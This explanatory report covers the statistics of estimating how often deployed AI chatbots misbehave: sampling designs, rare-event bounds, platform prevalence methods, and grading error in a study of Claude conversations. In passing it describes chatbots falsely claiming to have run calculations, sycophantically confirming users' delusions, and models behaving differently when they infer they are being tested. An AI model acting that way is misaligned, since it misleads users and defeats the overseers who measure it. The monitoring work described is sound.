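# Estimating how often deployed AI systems behave in a given way when users and data are only partly visible

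## What is being measured, and what can each observer see?

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and other products built on language models, and these systems occasionally behave in ways their makers did not intend. For example, a chatbot may claim to have run a calculation it never ran, or agree with a frightened user that the neighbours are sending coded messages. The rate, or prevalence, of such a behaviour is the share of messages, conversations or users in which it occurs. Medicine and opinion polling have long estimated rates, but with AI systems the main difficulty is access, because conversations are private, a few companies hold most of the logs, and even those companies see only part of the use of their models. Every observer therefore faces partial observability, which means seeing only some users, some conversations or some parts of a conversation, though to very different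 degrees.

### Why a test score is not a rate

Many published figures on model behaviour come from benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts with a rule for grading the replies. The result is the share of those prompts on which the model misbehaved. The rate in real use also depends on how often people bring the model each kind of situation, and a set of prompts that somebody wrote or picked for testing carries no information about that. Sort all use into contexts numbered 1 to n, and write w for a context's share of all use and p for the chance of the behaviour within it. Then

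rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the shares w add up to 1.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges than in long ones. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose short conversations make up 98% of use and the behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 of them, while long conversations make up 2% and it occurs in 1 in 100. The overall rate is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.000298, or about 30 per 100,000 conversations, and two thirds of the cases come from long conversations. Even with no grading mistakes, a test made only of short conversations would give 10 per 100,000, and a test split evenly between short and long would give 505, about seventeen times too high. If long conversations grew from 2% to 4% of use, the rate would rise to about 50 per 100,000 with no change in the model.

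In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why ordinary pre-release tests are a poor guide to rates. Each affects a different part of the sum. The tests may be too narrow, so that whole contexts are missing. Testers often choose prompts because they are likely to cause failures, which makes the weights wrong. Models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes p itself wrong. This last problem is the most serious because reweighting can't correct it.

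Reweighting does help with the second. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. They propose multiplying (1 − refusal rate) by the prevalence of that kind of request in real use, which gives one term of the sum above. They estimated prevalence from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their example model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 95.1% of its hate prompts. Such requests make up 0.05% and 0.14% of WildChat, so the estimates come to about 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries. This improves on a raw refusal rate, but it counts every reply that is not a refusal as harmful. It also assumes that the benchmark's self-harm prompts resemble what people actually type about self-harm,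 and much of the original doubt was about whether they do.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate describes the model together with the method of eliciting replies, the scoring rule, the threat the tester has in mind and the sampling method, rather than the model alone. Changing any of the other four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

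Better statistics on a benchmark do not close the gap between test results and behaviour in real use. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. This distinction is useful, but the similar questions are still test questions and are not weighted by real use. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST post by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists among the open questions how well pre-release tests predict behaviour after release.

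### Population, frame and two kinds of error

The weights are meaningful only once someone has defined the target population, which is all the use an estimate is meant to cover, whether or not anyone can observe it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws a helpful comparison with automated driving, where engineers evaluate a car for particular roads, weather and traffic, and need further evidence before they extend the conclusion to other conditions. On that view, the population is part of the claim, so nobody can check "chatbots rarely do this" until someone specifies which use it covers.

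The sampling frame is the part of the target population from which an observer can draw a sample, and coverage is the share of the target population that lies inside the frame. Even the company that runs a system may have a frame with incomplete coverage. For most of their experiments, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT's production traffic, meaning real use of a released system as recorded by the company that runs it. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and they excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, the Enterprise product, the coding tool Codex, conversations with file attachments, and everything that came through the API, the programming interface through which other software reaches the model. This left about 1.3 million conversations, and the researchers say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic. The frame is good for consumer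 chat but much weaker for all use of OpenAI's models, since most business use and most coding lie outside it.

An estimate from a sample of visible conversations is subject to both sampling error and selection bias. Sampling error comes from chance in which conversations are sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. If a random million conversations contain 100 cases, the estimate is 10 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 12. With four million conversations and the same rate, the interval narrows to about 9 to 11. Selection bias arises because the conversations the observer can see differ systematically from the hidden ones, and a larger sample does not remove it. For example, people may well switch to a temporary chat when the subject turns delicate. In that case, a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong number, and the size of the error depends on how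 much use is hidden and how different it is. The confidence interval reflects only sampling error, so it also leaves out grading error, the mistakes made by the person or system deciding whether a conversation shows the behaviour.

### Messages, conversations or users

A rate also needs a unit, such as users, conversations or replies, and the choice of unit can change the rate tenfold on the same data. In a hypothetical week, 10,000 users hold 100,000 conversations and receive 1,000,000 replies. Ten heavy users each receive 91 bad replies across 21 conversations, and another 90 users receive one each.

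| Unit | Cases | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message (model's reply) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Conversation | 300 | 100,000 | 0.3% |
| User | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things and have different weaknesses. If those ten people had opted out of data sharing, the rate per message would drop about elevenfold, to roughly 0.009%, while the rate per user would fall only from 1% to 0.9%. But the rate per user depends on the length of the window, because more people will have had at least one bad reply over a month than over a week, even if the model and its use haven't changed.

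Published figures show the same spread. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicide, they were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the definitions also differ. The figure for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

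These numbers estimate w, because they describe what users brought to the conversation, not how the model responded. For p, the chance that the model then responds badly, OpenAI reported that failures in challenging mental-health conversations had fallen by 65% in recent production traffic, but did not give the level they fell from. It also published a score on a hard test, where the new model met the company's standard in 92% of cases. But OpenAI had picked those cases as likely to produce failures, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". A reader therefore has an estimate of w but not of p, and cannot compute the rate of model misbehaviour.

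### Who can see what

The table sets out what five kinds of observer typically have to work with.

| Observer | Whose use is visible | Is the model's reasoning visible? | Is the total volume of use known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running the system | Users of its own apps and API, less what settings, contracts and privacy rules put off limits | Yes | Yes, for its own services |
| Business customer | Its own staff, on company accounts | A summary at most | Only its own |
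| Researcher with API access | Nobody's; only the researcher's own prompts and the replies | A summary at most | No |
| Researcher with donated chats | The donors' | At most what the app displayed or exported | Only the donors' |
| The public | That of people who post their chats or reach the news | Only fragments that someone publishes | Rounded totals that companies announce |

The column on reasoning matters most for a behaviour such as deception, because a grader often cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake by the reply alone. Current models usually work through a problem in text before they answer, and that text can help a grader tell the difference, but outsiders do not get it. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. Developers can ask for a summary written by a different model, but the newest models omit it by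 default. OpenAI likewise tells developers that reasoning tokens "are not visible via the API".

Anthropic's Enterprise customers can export all of their organisation's chats, including files and tool calls, as described in *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*, but chats that employees have deleted come back without their content. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* offers conversation logs to Enterprise and Edu workspaces with a retention period of 30 days, so customers who want a longer series have to keep downloading them. Firms that build their own products on Claude must rely on their own logs, because Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* excludes prompts and responses for them. An organisation with good logs can estimate fairly well how often a behaviour occurs when its own staff use the system, but it has no way of knowing whether its staff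 resemble other users.

The last column gives the denominator. Without a total, a count of cases can't be turned into a rate. With a rough total, the public can at least turn a rate into a number of people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the 0.07% by roughly 800 million weekly users to get about 560,000 people. That figure reflects both the rounding of the total and the uncertainty in the 0.07%, which OpenAI expects may change materially as its methods mature.

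### The gaps that NIST found

In March 2026 NIST published the broadest official survey of these blind spots, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It combined a review of 87 papers with three online workshops held in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and one for NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and papers by theme. The team worked from notes, without recordings. The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but the attendances it lists (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. It describes what practitioners find difficult but contains no rates, and the number of times a problem came up does not measure its size.

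The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

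The behaviours considered here belong to more than one of these categories. Rao and colleagues place deceptive behaviour under security, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, under human factors. A company that organised its teams this way might well measure the two with different samples and graders.

Several of the gaps concern coverage. Participants wanted to know who uses a system, such as children, doctors or people in elder care, but mostly could not find out without collecting identifying information. They could see little of what third-party applications do with a model. Employers could not see when staff asked a chatbot work questions from personal accounts. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are an extreme case. A researcher can run one and read its reasoning in full, but there may be no central operator with logs of everyone's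 use, and so no sampling frame or total count of uses.

Sharing data would fill some of these gaps, but the law or a contract often forbids it. Activity logs may contain personal data, and privacy commitments to enterprise customers may block disclosure. Two years earlier, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argued in *Position* that governments should collect and connect data on how people use AI, which applications they use it in, and what incidents occur. Such data could supply denominators that no outside observer now has.

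Other gaps are forms of selection bias. One participant told Rao and colleagues that pop-up surveys tend to draw answers only from unhappy people. Another complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a count of incidents partly measures what journalists found interesting. Some harms never become incidents because they are spread thinly over thousands of people and nobody can observe them in a single case.

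It is also hard to know what a true case looks like, because reliable labels for real conversations arrive late, are expensive or do not exist. A grader therefore has no firm reference to check against. One participant called the measuring and recording of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

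## How should conversations be sampled when the behaviour is rare?

Suppose a chat service handled 10 million conversations last month and 1,000 of them show some behaviour, a rate of 1 in 10,000. The company does not know this rate and can grade only 10,000 conversations, so it has to choose which ones. Assume for now that the grader never makes a mistake and that the company can sample from the whole log. Even then, the choice of sampling design matters a great deal, and no design fully solves the problem.

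### Drawing at random

In simple random sampling, every conversation has the same chance of selection, here 1 in 1,000. The share of cases in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate, meaning it would be right on average over many samples. But the company draws only one sample. It has a 37% chance of finding no cases and estimating a rate of zero, a 37% chance of finding exactly one and estimating the rate correctly, and a 26% chance of finding two or more and estimating at least double the true rate.

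A random sample with no cases still gives the company an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random conversations contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So when n random draws contain no cases, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for n > 30 to surgeons, some of whom were claiming operations without any deaths or complications. For the chat service, 10,000 conversations with no cases would give a limit of 3 in 10,000, which is correct but three times the real rate of 1 in 10,000.

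A more precise estimate requires many more cases. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, an account of how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos, Liu says that roughly 100 cases are needed to keep the relative error within 20%. If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a random sample would need about a million conversations to include that many cases.

### Strata, and the cases a screen misses

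Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, samples each one separately and combines the results, weighted by the groups' true sizes. It helps when the rate differs sharply between groups. A screen, meaning a quick first filter that picks out conversations for closer grading, can create such groups. If the screen flags 1% of traffic, or 100,000 conversations, and these contain 900 of the 1,000 cases, the rate is 90 per 10,000 among flagged conversations and about 0.1 per 10,000 among the other 9.9 million.

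The company now grades 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations. It finds about 45 cases among the flagged ones. Since flagged conversations are 1% of traffic, they contribute 0.01 × 45/5,000, or 0.9 per 10,000, to the overall rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.2. The expected number of cases in the unflagged sample is 0.05, so the company will find none about 95% of the time. If it finds none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/5,000, or 6 per 10,000, for the rate among unflagged conversations. That limit applies to 99% of traffic, and it is about sixty times the true rate there and six times the true overall rate.

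Adding the parts together gives an estimate of 0.9 per 10,000 and an upper limit of nearly 7. A random sample with no cases would have given an upper limit of 3. The company's 45 cases give it a firm lower limit of about 0.7 per 10,000. The upper limit comes almost entirely from cases the screen might have missed. Improving the screen does not lower it, because the rule of three depends only on how many conversations someone graded. Even if the screen had caught 999 of the 1,000 cases, grading 5,000 unflagged conversations and finding no cases would still leave a limit of 6 per 10,000.

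Dividing 0.9 by 0.9 gives the company the right answer if the screen does catch 90% of cases, as claimed, but this sample can't confirm that figure. The sample contains no cases among the unflagged conversations, so the screen's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) could be anywhere from about 13% to 100%. Sensitivity is normally estimated from a collection of known cases, and the estimate will be too high if an earlier version of the screen found those cases.

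Lawyers who search company files for evidence have the same difficulty. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) notes that a small sample of the documents a search left behind may contain nothing relevant, which makes the search look perfect. People who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to keep that sample small. In one of Webber's examples, the search found 25% of the relevant documents, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents averaged 31%. Webber found that a sample of about 20% retrieved and 80% unretrieved documents gave close to the narrowest confidence interval in a range of scenarios.

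The chat example leads to nearly the same advice. The table compares several ways of dividing the 10,000 gradings. The standard error is how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate over repeated samples, as a percentage of that rate. The last column is the most that unflagged conversations could add to the overall rate if the company finds no cases among them.

| Flagged graded | Unflagged graded | Cases expected | Standard error | Upper limit from unflagged part, per 10,000 |
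|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 1 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 2,300 | 7,700 | 21 | 41% | 3.9 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 45 | 46% | 5.9 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 81 | 100% | 29.7 |

The design in the first row samples each stratum in proportion to its size and is barely more precise than a random sample. The design in the last row finds 81 times as many cases as the first but is no more precise. The number of cases found is therefore a poor measure of a design's quality, although people running such systems see it first.

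The split in the second row gives the smallest standard error, but the company would have needed to know the rate in each stratum beforehand to calculate it. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, therefore regard the optimal split as generally infeasible. They divide the sample in proportion to stratum size, then sample risky items more heavily within each stratum.

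### Weights for unequal chances

A screen that answers only yes or no throws information away. Many screens produce a risk score, and the company can give every conversation its own chance of selection according to that score. It then has to correct for having favoured some conversations over others. Let N be the number of conversations, let yᵢ be 1 if conversation i shows the behaviour and 0 if not, and let πᵢ be the chance that conversation i enters the sample. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each case by its chance of selection:

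estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the sampled conversations

To see why this estimate is unbiased, let Rᵢ = 1 if conversation i enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is then (1/N) × Σ yᵢRᵢ/πᵢ, summed over all N conversations. Over repeated samples Rᵢ averages πᵢ, so Rᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, each term averages yᵢ, and the estimate averages the true rate. A bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. However, every πᵢ must be known and above zero. If the company never draws conversations below some score, the estimate misses any cases among them, and weighting can't correct for this.

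With 5,000 graded on each side of the screen, a flagged case has a weight of 20 and an unflagged case a weight of 1,980. About 95% of samples contain no unflagged case and give an estimate close to 0.9 per 10,000. In the other 5% or so, a single unflagged case raises the estimate to about 2.9, almost three times the true rate, and two would raise it further. The estimator is unbiased, so its average is exactly the true rate of 1, but about 70% of individual samples give an estimate below that. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models that write code. Where the sampled failures matched few of a model's real ones, weighted estimates fell far below a direct count, or far above it when one rare failure appeared once and dominated the estimate.

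Liu derives how strongly to skew a sample in importance sampling, which means drawing from a deliberately skewed distribution and weighting the results to correct for it. The variance depends on each conversation's chance of being a case divided by its chance of selection, summed over all conversations. For a fixed number of gradings, the variance is lowest when the chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the chance of being a case. In the worked example, a flagged conversation is about 890 times as likely to be a case as an unflagged one, so the company should be about 30 times as likely to draw it. This gives the 2,300 to 7,700 split in the table. Drawing in direct proportion to the risk gives the 9,000 to 1,000 split, whose standard error is no lower than that of a random sample.

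Sampling with a poor score can be less efficient than random sampling. On a small breast-cancer dataset, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that importance sampling alone had 0.92 times the efficiency of a random sample, and that combining it with strata raised this to 1.65. On a set of handwritten digits, the combination did worse than importance sampling alone (2.20 against 3.44). The error rates in their six datasets ran from 0.44% to almost 19%, so even the lowest was 44 times the rate in the chat example. Gains at those rates are weak evidence of how well the method works when a whole stratum yields no cases.

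### Screening in two stages

If screening all 10 million conversations costs too much, the company can screen a large random sample and use the results to choose a smaller sample to grade. Statisticians usually call this two-phase sampling, because the chances of selection in the second draw depend on the results of the first. *Stage vs phase* (2024) explains that multiplying the chances from the two draws still gives weights with the property used in the proof above, so the same estimator works. A random million conversations would contain 100 cases, give or take about 10. If the company screened that million and graded 5,000 conversations on each side of the screen, the standard error would be about 48%, compared with 46% when it screens all 10 million.

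Medical researchers have used this design for decades, with a quick questionnaire or test in the first phase and a full diagnosis in the second. Its best-known pitfall is verification bias, which arises when researchers treat the diagnosed people as a random sample of everyone. In the chat example, this mistake would give a rate of 45 cases in 10,000 graded conversations, which is 45 times the true rate. Alonzo and Pepe (2003), in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, compared corrections based on reweighting and on filling in the missing diagnoses, and preferred a method that is less sensitive to wrong assumptions.

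*The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* explains that the second phase also shows how accurate the screen is, since some conversations now have both a screening result and a full grade. This only works if enough unflagged conversations receive a full grade. For a disease affecting 1% of people and a test with 70% sensitivity that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests* calculates that about 94% of full diagnoses should go to people who tested negative. People who run a screen usually want to do the opposite, because they find more cases by reading flagged conversations.

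### Conversations that come in bunches

The formulas above assume that the company draws conversations one at a time from the whole log. It is often easier to pick users and grade all their conversations. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million users with ten each, and the 1,000 cases come from 200 of those users with five each. The company picks 1,000 users at random and grades all 10,000 of their conversations. The expected number of cases is still one, but the chance of finding none rises from 37% to 82%, because the cases are concentrated in so few users.

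The design effect measures this loss. It is the variance of an estimate under the design actually used, divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For groups of equal size it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of conversations graded per user and ρ is the correlation between two conversations of the same user, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' conversations) to 1 (always the same result). In the example ρ is about 0.44, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.44, or about 5. The 10,000 conversations carry as much information as 2,000 independent ones, and if the company finds no cases the rule of three gives a limit of 15 per 10,000 instead of 3.

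Drawing single conversations across all users avoids the loss, however the cases are distributed. Researchers who receive whole chat histories from donors can't do this, and it doesn't suit those who want a rate per user or who study a behaviour that builds up over several sessions, such as reinforcing a delusion. In those cases the sampling unit is the user, and a study with 50 donors and 20,000 conversations has an effective sample size closer to 50 than to 20,000. The formula also applies when every reply in a sampled conversation is graded, because those replies are related.

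### How YouTube and Pinterest handle rare violations

Content platforms have dealt with rare cases and limited reviewing for years. YouTube publishes a Violative View Rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the estimated share of video views in a quarter that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules, excluding spam. The estimate comes from a sample of views that reviewers judge. Analysis Group's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) summarises a review by the statistician Arnold Barnett, who called the approach "thoroughly sensible". Google paid for the review, but Barnett saw internal documents and interviewed the company's data scientists.

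Liu describes how YouTube samples videos for estimates of this kind. A classifier scores each video, YouTube uses past reviews to turn the scores into estimated risks, and the square-root rule sets each video's chance of selection. If past reviews found no violations among low-scoring videos, their estimated risk is zero and the rule would never sample them again, even if some contain violations. Uploaders also learn to evade the classifier, which gives more violating videos low scores. YouTube therefore mixes the skewed sample with an ordinary random one. If a fraction λ of the draws is random, no item can weigh more than 1/λ times what it would in a purely random sample. Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. In the chat example, an even split gives unflagged cases 1.98 times the weight they would have in a random sample, close to the limit of 2 at the cautious end of that range.

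YouTube also groups scores into a few strata and divides by the number of items reviewed in each. This more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%, a useful gain but much smaller than the tripling might suggest. In a simulation with 1,000 reviews, when the reviews found no violations in the low-risk stratum, the standard formula gave a standard error that was on average 40% too small. The gap is larger in the worked example, where a typical sample would give a standard error of 0.13 per 10,000 when the real figure is 0.46. Standard intervals performed poorly in Liu's tests until the sample reached about 100,000, and YouTube switched to the stratified Wilson interval, which allows for strata with few or no cases.

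Pinterest has gone further by replacing most human reviewers with a language model. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that had run daily for more than a year. It gives each item a weight of

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views that day, s is a risk score from the company's safety models, and ν and γ control how strongly each counts. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero, and items without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median. Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1, draws between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy in the configurations it describes, and has the language model label them. The estimate then divides by the chances of selection, so the score never serves as a label. A companion paper, Xu, Paek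 and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, gives the reason: reusing the signals that already drive enforcement amounts to "grading our own homework" and tends to understate the rate.

In production at Pinterest, favouring risky items raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times in three policy areas. Pinterest doesn't disclose its actual rates, so the evidence on precision comes from a simulation with 10,000 labels and a true rate of about 0.5%. Raising γ, the exponent on the risk score, from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few very large weights dominated every estimate. These results are consistent with the square-root rule because the simulated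 score rises much more slowly than the real risk, so even squaring it favours risky items only moderately.

Dobi and colleagues also tested drift, the gradual loss of accuracy in a score as content changes, by making the simulated score worse at separating violations from ordinary items. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by 27% and then 63%. When Pinterest replaces its scoring model, it runs the old and new scores side by side and checks that the estimates agree to within sampling error. It tracks the number of violations found as well as the effective sample size, which reflects the precision lost to unequal weights, because the effective sample size barely changed when the score deteriorated.

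The simulation favours the method in one respect, because very few of its violations get low scores. With the settings that Dobi and colleagues publish, fewer than 1 in 1,000 violations score below 0.2 before drift sets in, whereas the screen in the chat example misses 10% of cases. The simulation shows that the weights work when the score is informative throughout its range, but it hardly tests them when a substantial share of cases looks entirely ordinary.

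### What carries over to AI conversations

The same mathematics applies to AI conversations. An AI company can score its conversations, give each a known chance of selection above zero, weight the results and keep a random component in every sample. Pinterest's side-by-side check is worth copying because AI companies often replace their models, and without the check the effect of a new screen could be mistaken for a change in behaviour. Researchers studying Claude conversations have already used a screen in this way.

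The main weakness of this method is the score. Platforms have trained classifiers on years of reviewed violations, and nudity and spam are usually recognisable from the content, but a chatbot's false claim to have run a calculation looks just like a true one. A screen for deception may therefore miss convincing lies, which differ in kind from the clumsy ones it catches. For such behaviours, a company has reason to review more unflagged conversations than the square-root rule suggests, because the rule relies on an estimate of their risk that may be badly wrong.

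Popular items also make sampling easier for platforms. On Pinterest, one label can cover an item with a million views, so a sample that favours popular items accounts for a large part of what people saw. Private conversations are usually seen by only one person, and each label covers a single conversation. A company that wants a rate per message still has to give long conversations more weight, much as a platform does with popular items. It must also watch for missing grades. Liu warns that if violations take longer to review, leaving out unfinished reviews lowers the estimate. A language model grader that fails on very long transcripts would also lower the estimate if long conversations contain a large share of the cases.

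Dobi and colleagues leave estimating the share of users who saw at least one violation to future work, and suggest sampling users first and then views within each user. For chatbots, this share is often the figure people most want, but the platforms' published methods do not estimate it. Sampling users first also brings back the full design effect.

Cheaper grading may change the problem most. Pinterest estimates that labelling with language models cuts costs by about 95%, and it processes over a million items a day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that AI tools will help measure violations in its next reports. If the chat service could grade a million conversations, it could drop the screen and use a simple random sample. That sample would contain about 100 cases, enough for a relative error of about 20%, and the cases a screen misses would no longer matter. But if the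 grader wrongly marked just 1 in 10,000 of the 999,900 conversations without the behaviour, the measured rate would double.

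## How does a company turn its logs into a rate, and how much do grading errors matter?

A company that holds the logs can draw almost any sample it wants, but it still needs a grader to decide which conversations count as cases, and the grader makes mistakes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of this process. The researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might lead people into false beliefs, or that people were handing over their moral judgements and personal decisions to it. They call this disempowerment potential.

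### From a week of chats to a count

The team drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from consumer traffic on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened them and passed on 110,233, or 7.35%. It dropped conversations with nothing relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales cover the potential for distorted beliefs about reality, distorted value judgements and distorted actions. The other four cover circumstances that may raise the risk, such as the user's vulnerability or emotional attachment to the chatbot.

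Written definitions determine what counts. For example, reality distortion potential is severe when Claude explicitly confirms a delusion, or keeps validating a conspiracy theory through a long conversation in which the user rarely pushes back. Role-play and ordinary failures, such as a wrong calculation or faulty code, don't count.

To find out what the flagged conversations had in common without reading them, the researchers used Clio, a method that Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024. Opus writes a short description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation. Software converts each description into a list of numbers and uses these to group similar descriptions into clusters. A model then summarises each cluster, with illustrative phrases but no verbatim quotes, and the researchers read only the summaries. This produced 132 clusters from about 7,200 conversations with moderate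 or severe reality distortion potential. The most common pattern was sycophancy, in which users sought confirmation of a belief and Claude supplied it. Clio protects privacy well, but nobody can open a flagged conversation to check its grade. During development, the team noticed that some summaries did not match the underlying chats.

The study measures the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or does afterwards. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about an illness. Whether harm follows depends on how the doctor uses that control. The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted.

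### The rates

The study reports intervals for the last two rows of this table. The other intervals come from applying the study's method, the Wilson score, to its published rates and sample size.

| What the conversation shows | Share of conversations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.072–0.081% |
| Severe value judgement distortion potential | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) | 0.044–0.051% |
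| Severe action distortion potential | 0.017% (1 in 6,000) | 0.015–0.019% |
| Severe user vulnerability | 0.30% (1 in 330) | 0.29–0.31% |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 0.045–0.052% |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% | 0.016–0.021% |

Opus looked for actual distortion in every conversation with moderate or severe potential, which is why the last row can exceed the third.

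The rate varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% on health or on society and culture, and under 1% on software development, which accounts for roughly 40% of use. A chart in Anthropic's summary of the study shows slightly higher figures, with relationships at about 9.5%. Either way, a chatbot used mainly for personal advice could have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if the two behaved identically within each topic.

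The figures cover several models combined, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling 62% of the traffic, Haiku 4.5 22% and Opus 4.5 13%. Sharma and colleagues apply the first rate to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and get 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. They expect rates to vary between providers, so this number illustrates the scale and is not an estimate for any real service. They also found an upward trend over the preceding year, though in a different and less representative set of conversations.

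### How well did anyone check the grades?

The intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, but they assume every grade is correct, and the evidence for that is much weaker. One person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 comparisons. Opus matched the human exactly in 74% of them and came within one level in 96%. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a grader that rated everything mild would do so on every conversation the human didn't rate severe.

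Grading errors between neighbouring levels matter here because the levels differ so much in frequency. In Anthropic's chart, about 1 in 113 conversations has moderate action distortion potential and 1 in 6,000 has severe. If Opus wrongly graded 2% of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors would account for the entire severe count. For reality distortion, where about 1 in 245 conversations is moderate, Opus would have to misgrade 19% of them. The severe rate for reality distortion is therefore less sensitive to these errors, but neither rate is as certain as its interval suggests.

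The clusters revealed one systematic mistake. The authority scale is meant to identify users who treat Claude as their superior, but it also picked out users who made Claude call them "Master". This reversed pattern was the second most common in that category.

To check the screen, the researchers ran Haiku and Opus on another 5,000 conversations. The screen kept almost 90% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. This figure measures how well Haiku agrees with Opus, so it doesn't account for cases that both models miss. Such cases are plausible because if a Claude model validates a false belief that it misjudges as reasonable, another Claude model may well make the same error when grading the conversation.

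Both checks also used conversations from a different population, users who had given a reply a thumbs up or down. Sending that feedback shares the full text with Anthropic, so staff may read it, but they may not read ordinary chats. The screen kept about 22% of the feedback conversations but only 7% of ordinary traffic, so the two populations clearly differ. Nobody graded the 1.39 million conversations that the screen dropped from the main sample, so weighting can't recover the cases among them. If the screen does keep 88% of severe cases in ordinary traffic, the rate should be about 0.086% rather than 0.076%.

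The figures for actual distortion have even less support, because the team refined those instructions on a handful of positive examples. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, since many people never come back to tell the chatbot what happened. That holds only if missed cases outnumber false alarms. At a measured rate of 0.048%, a false alarm in 1 of every 4,000 conversations would account for about half of the total. The researchers say that their method gives a broad picture, not high-precision estimates.

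### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

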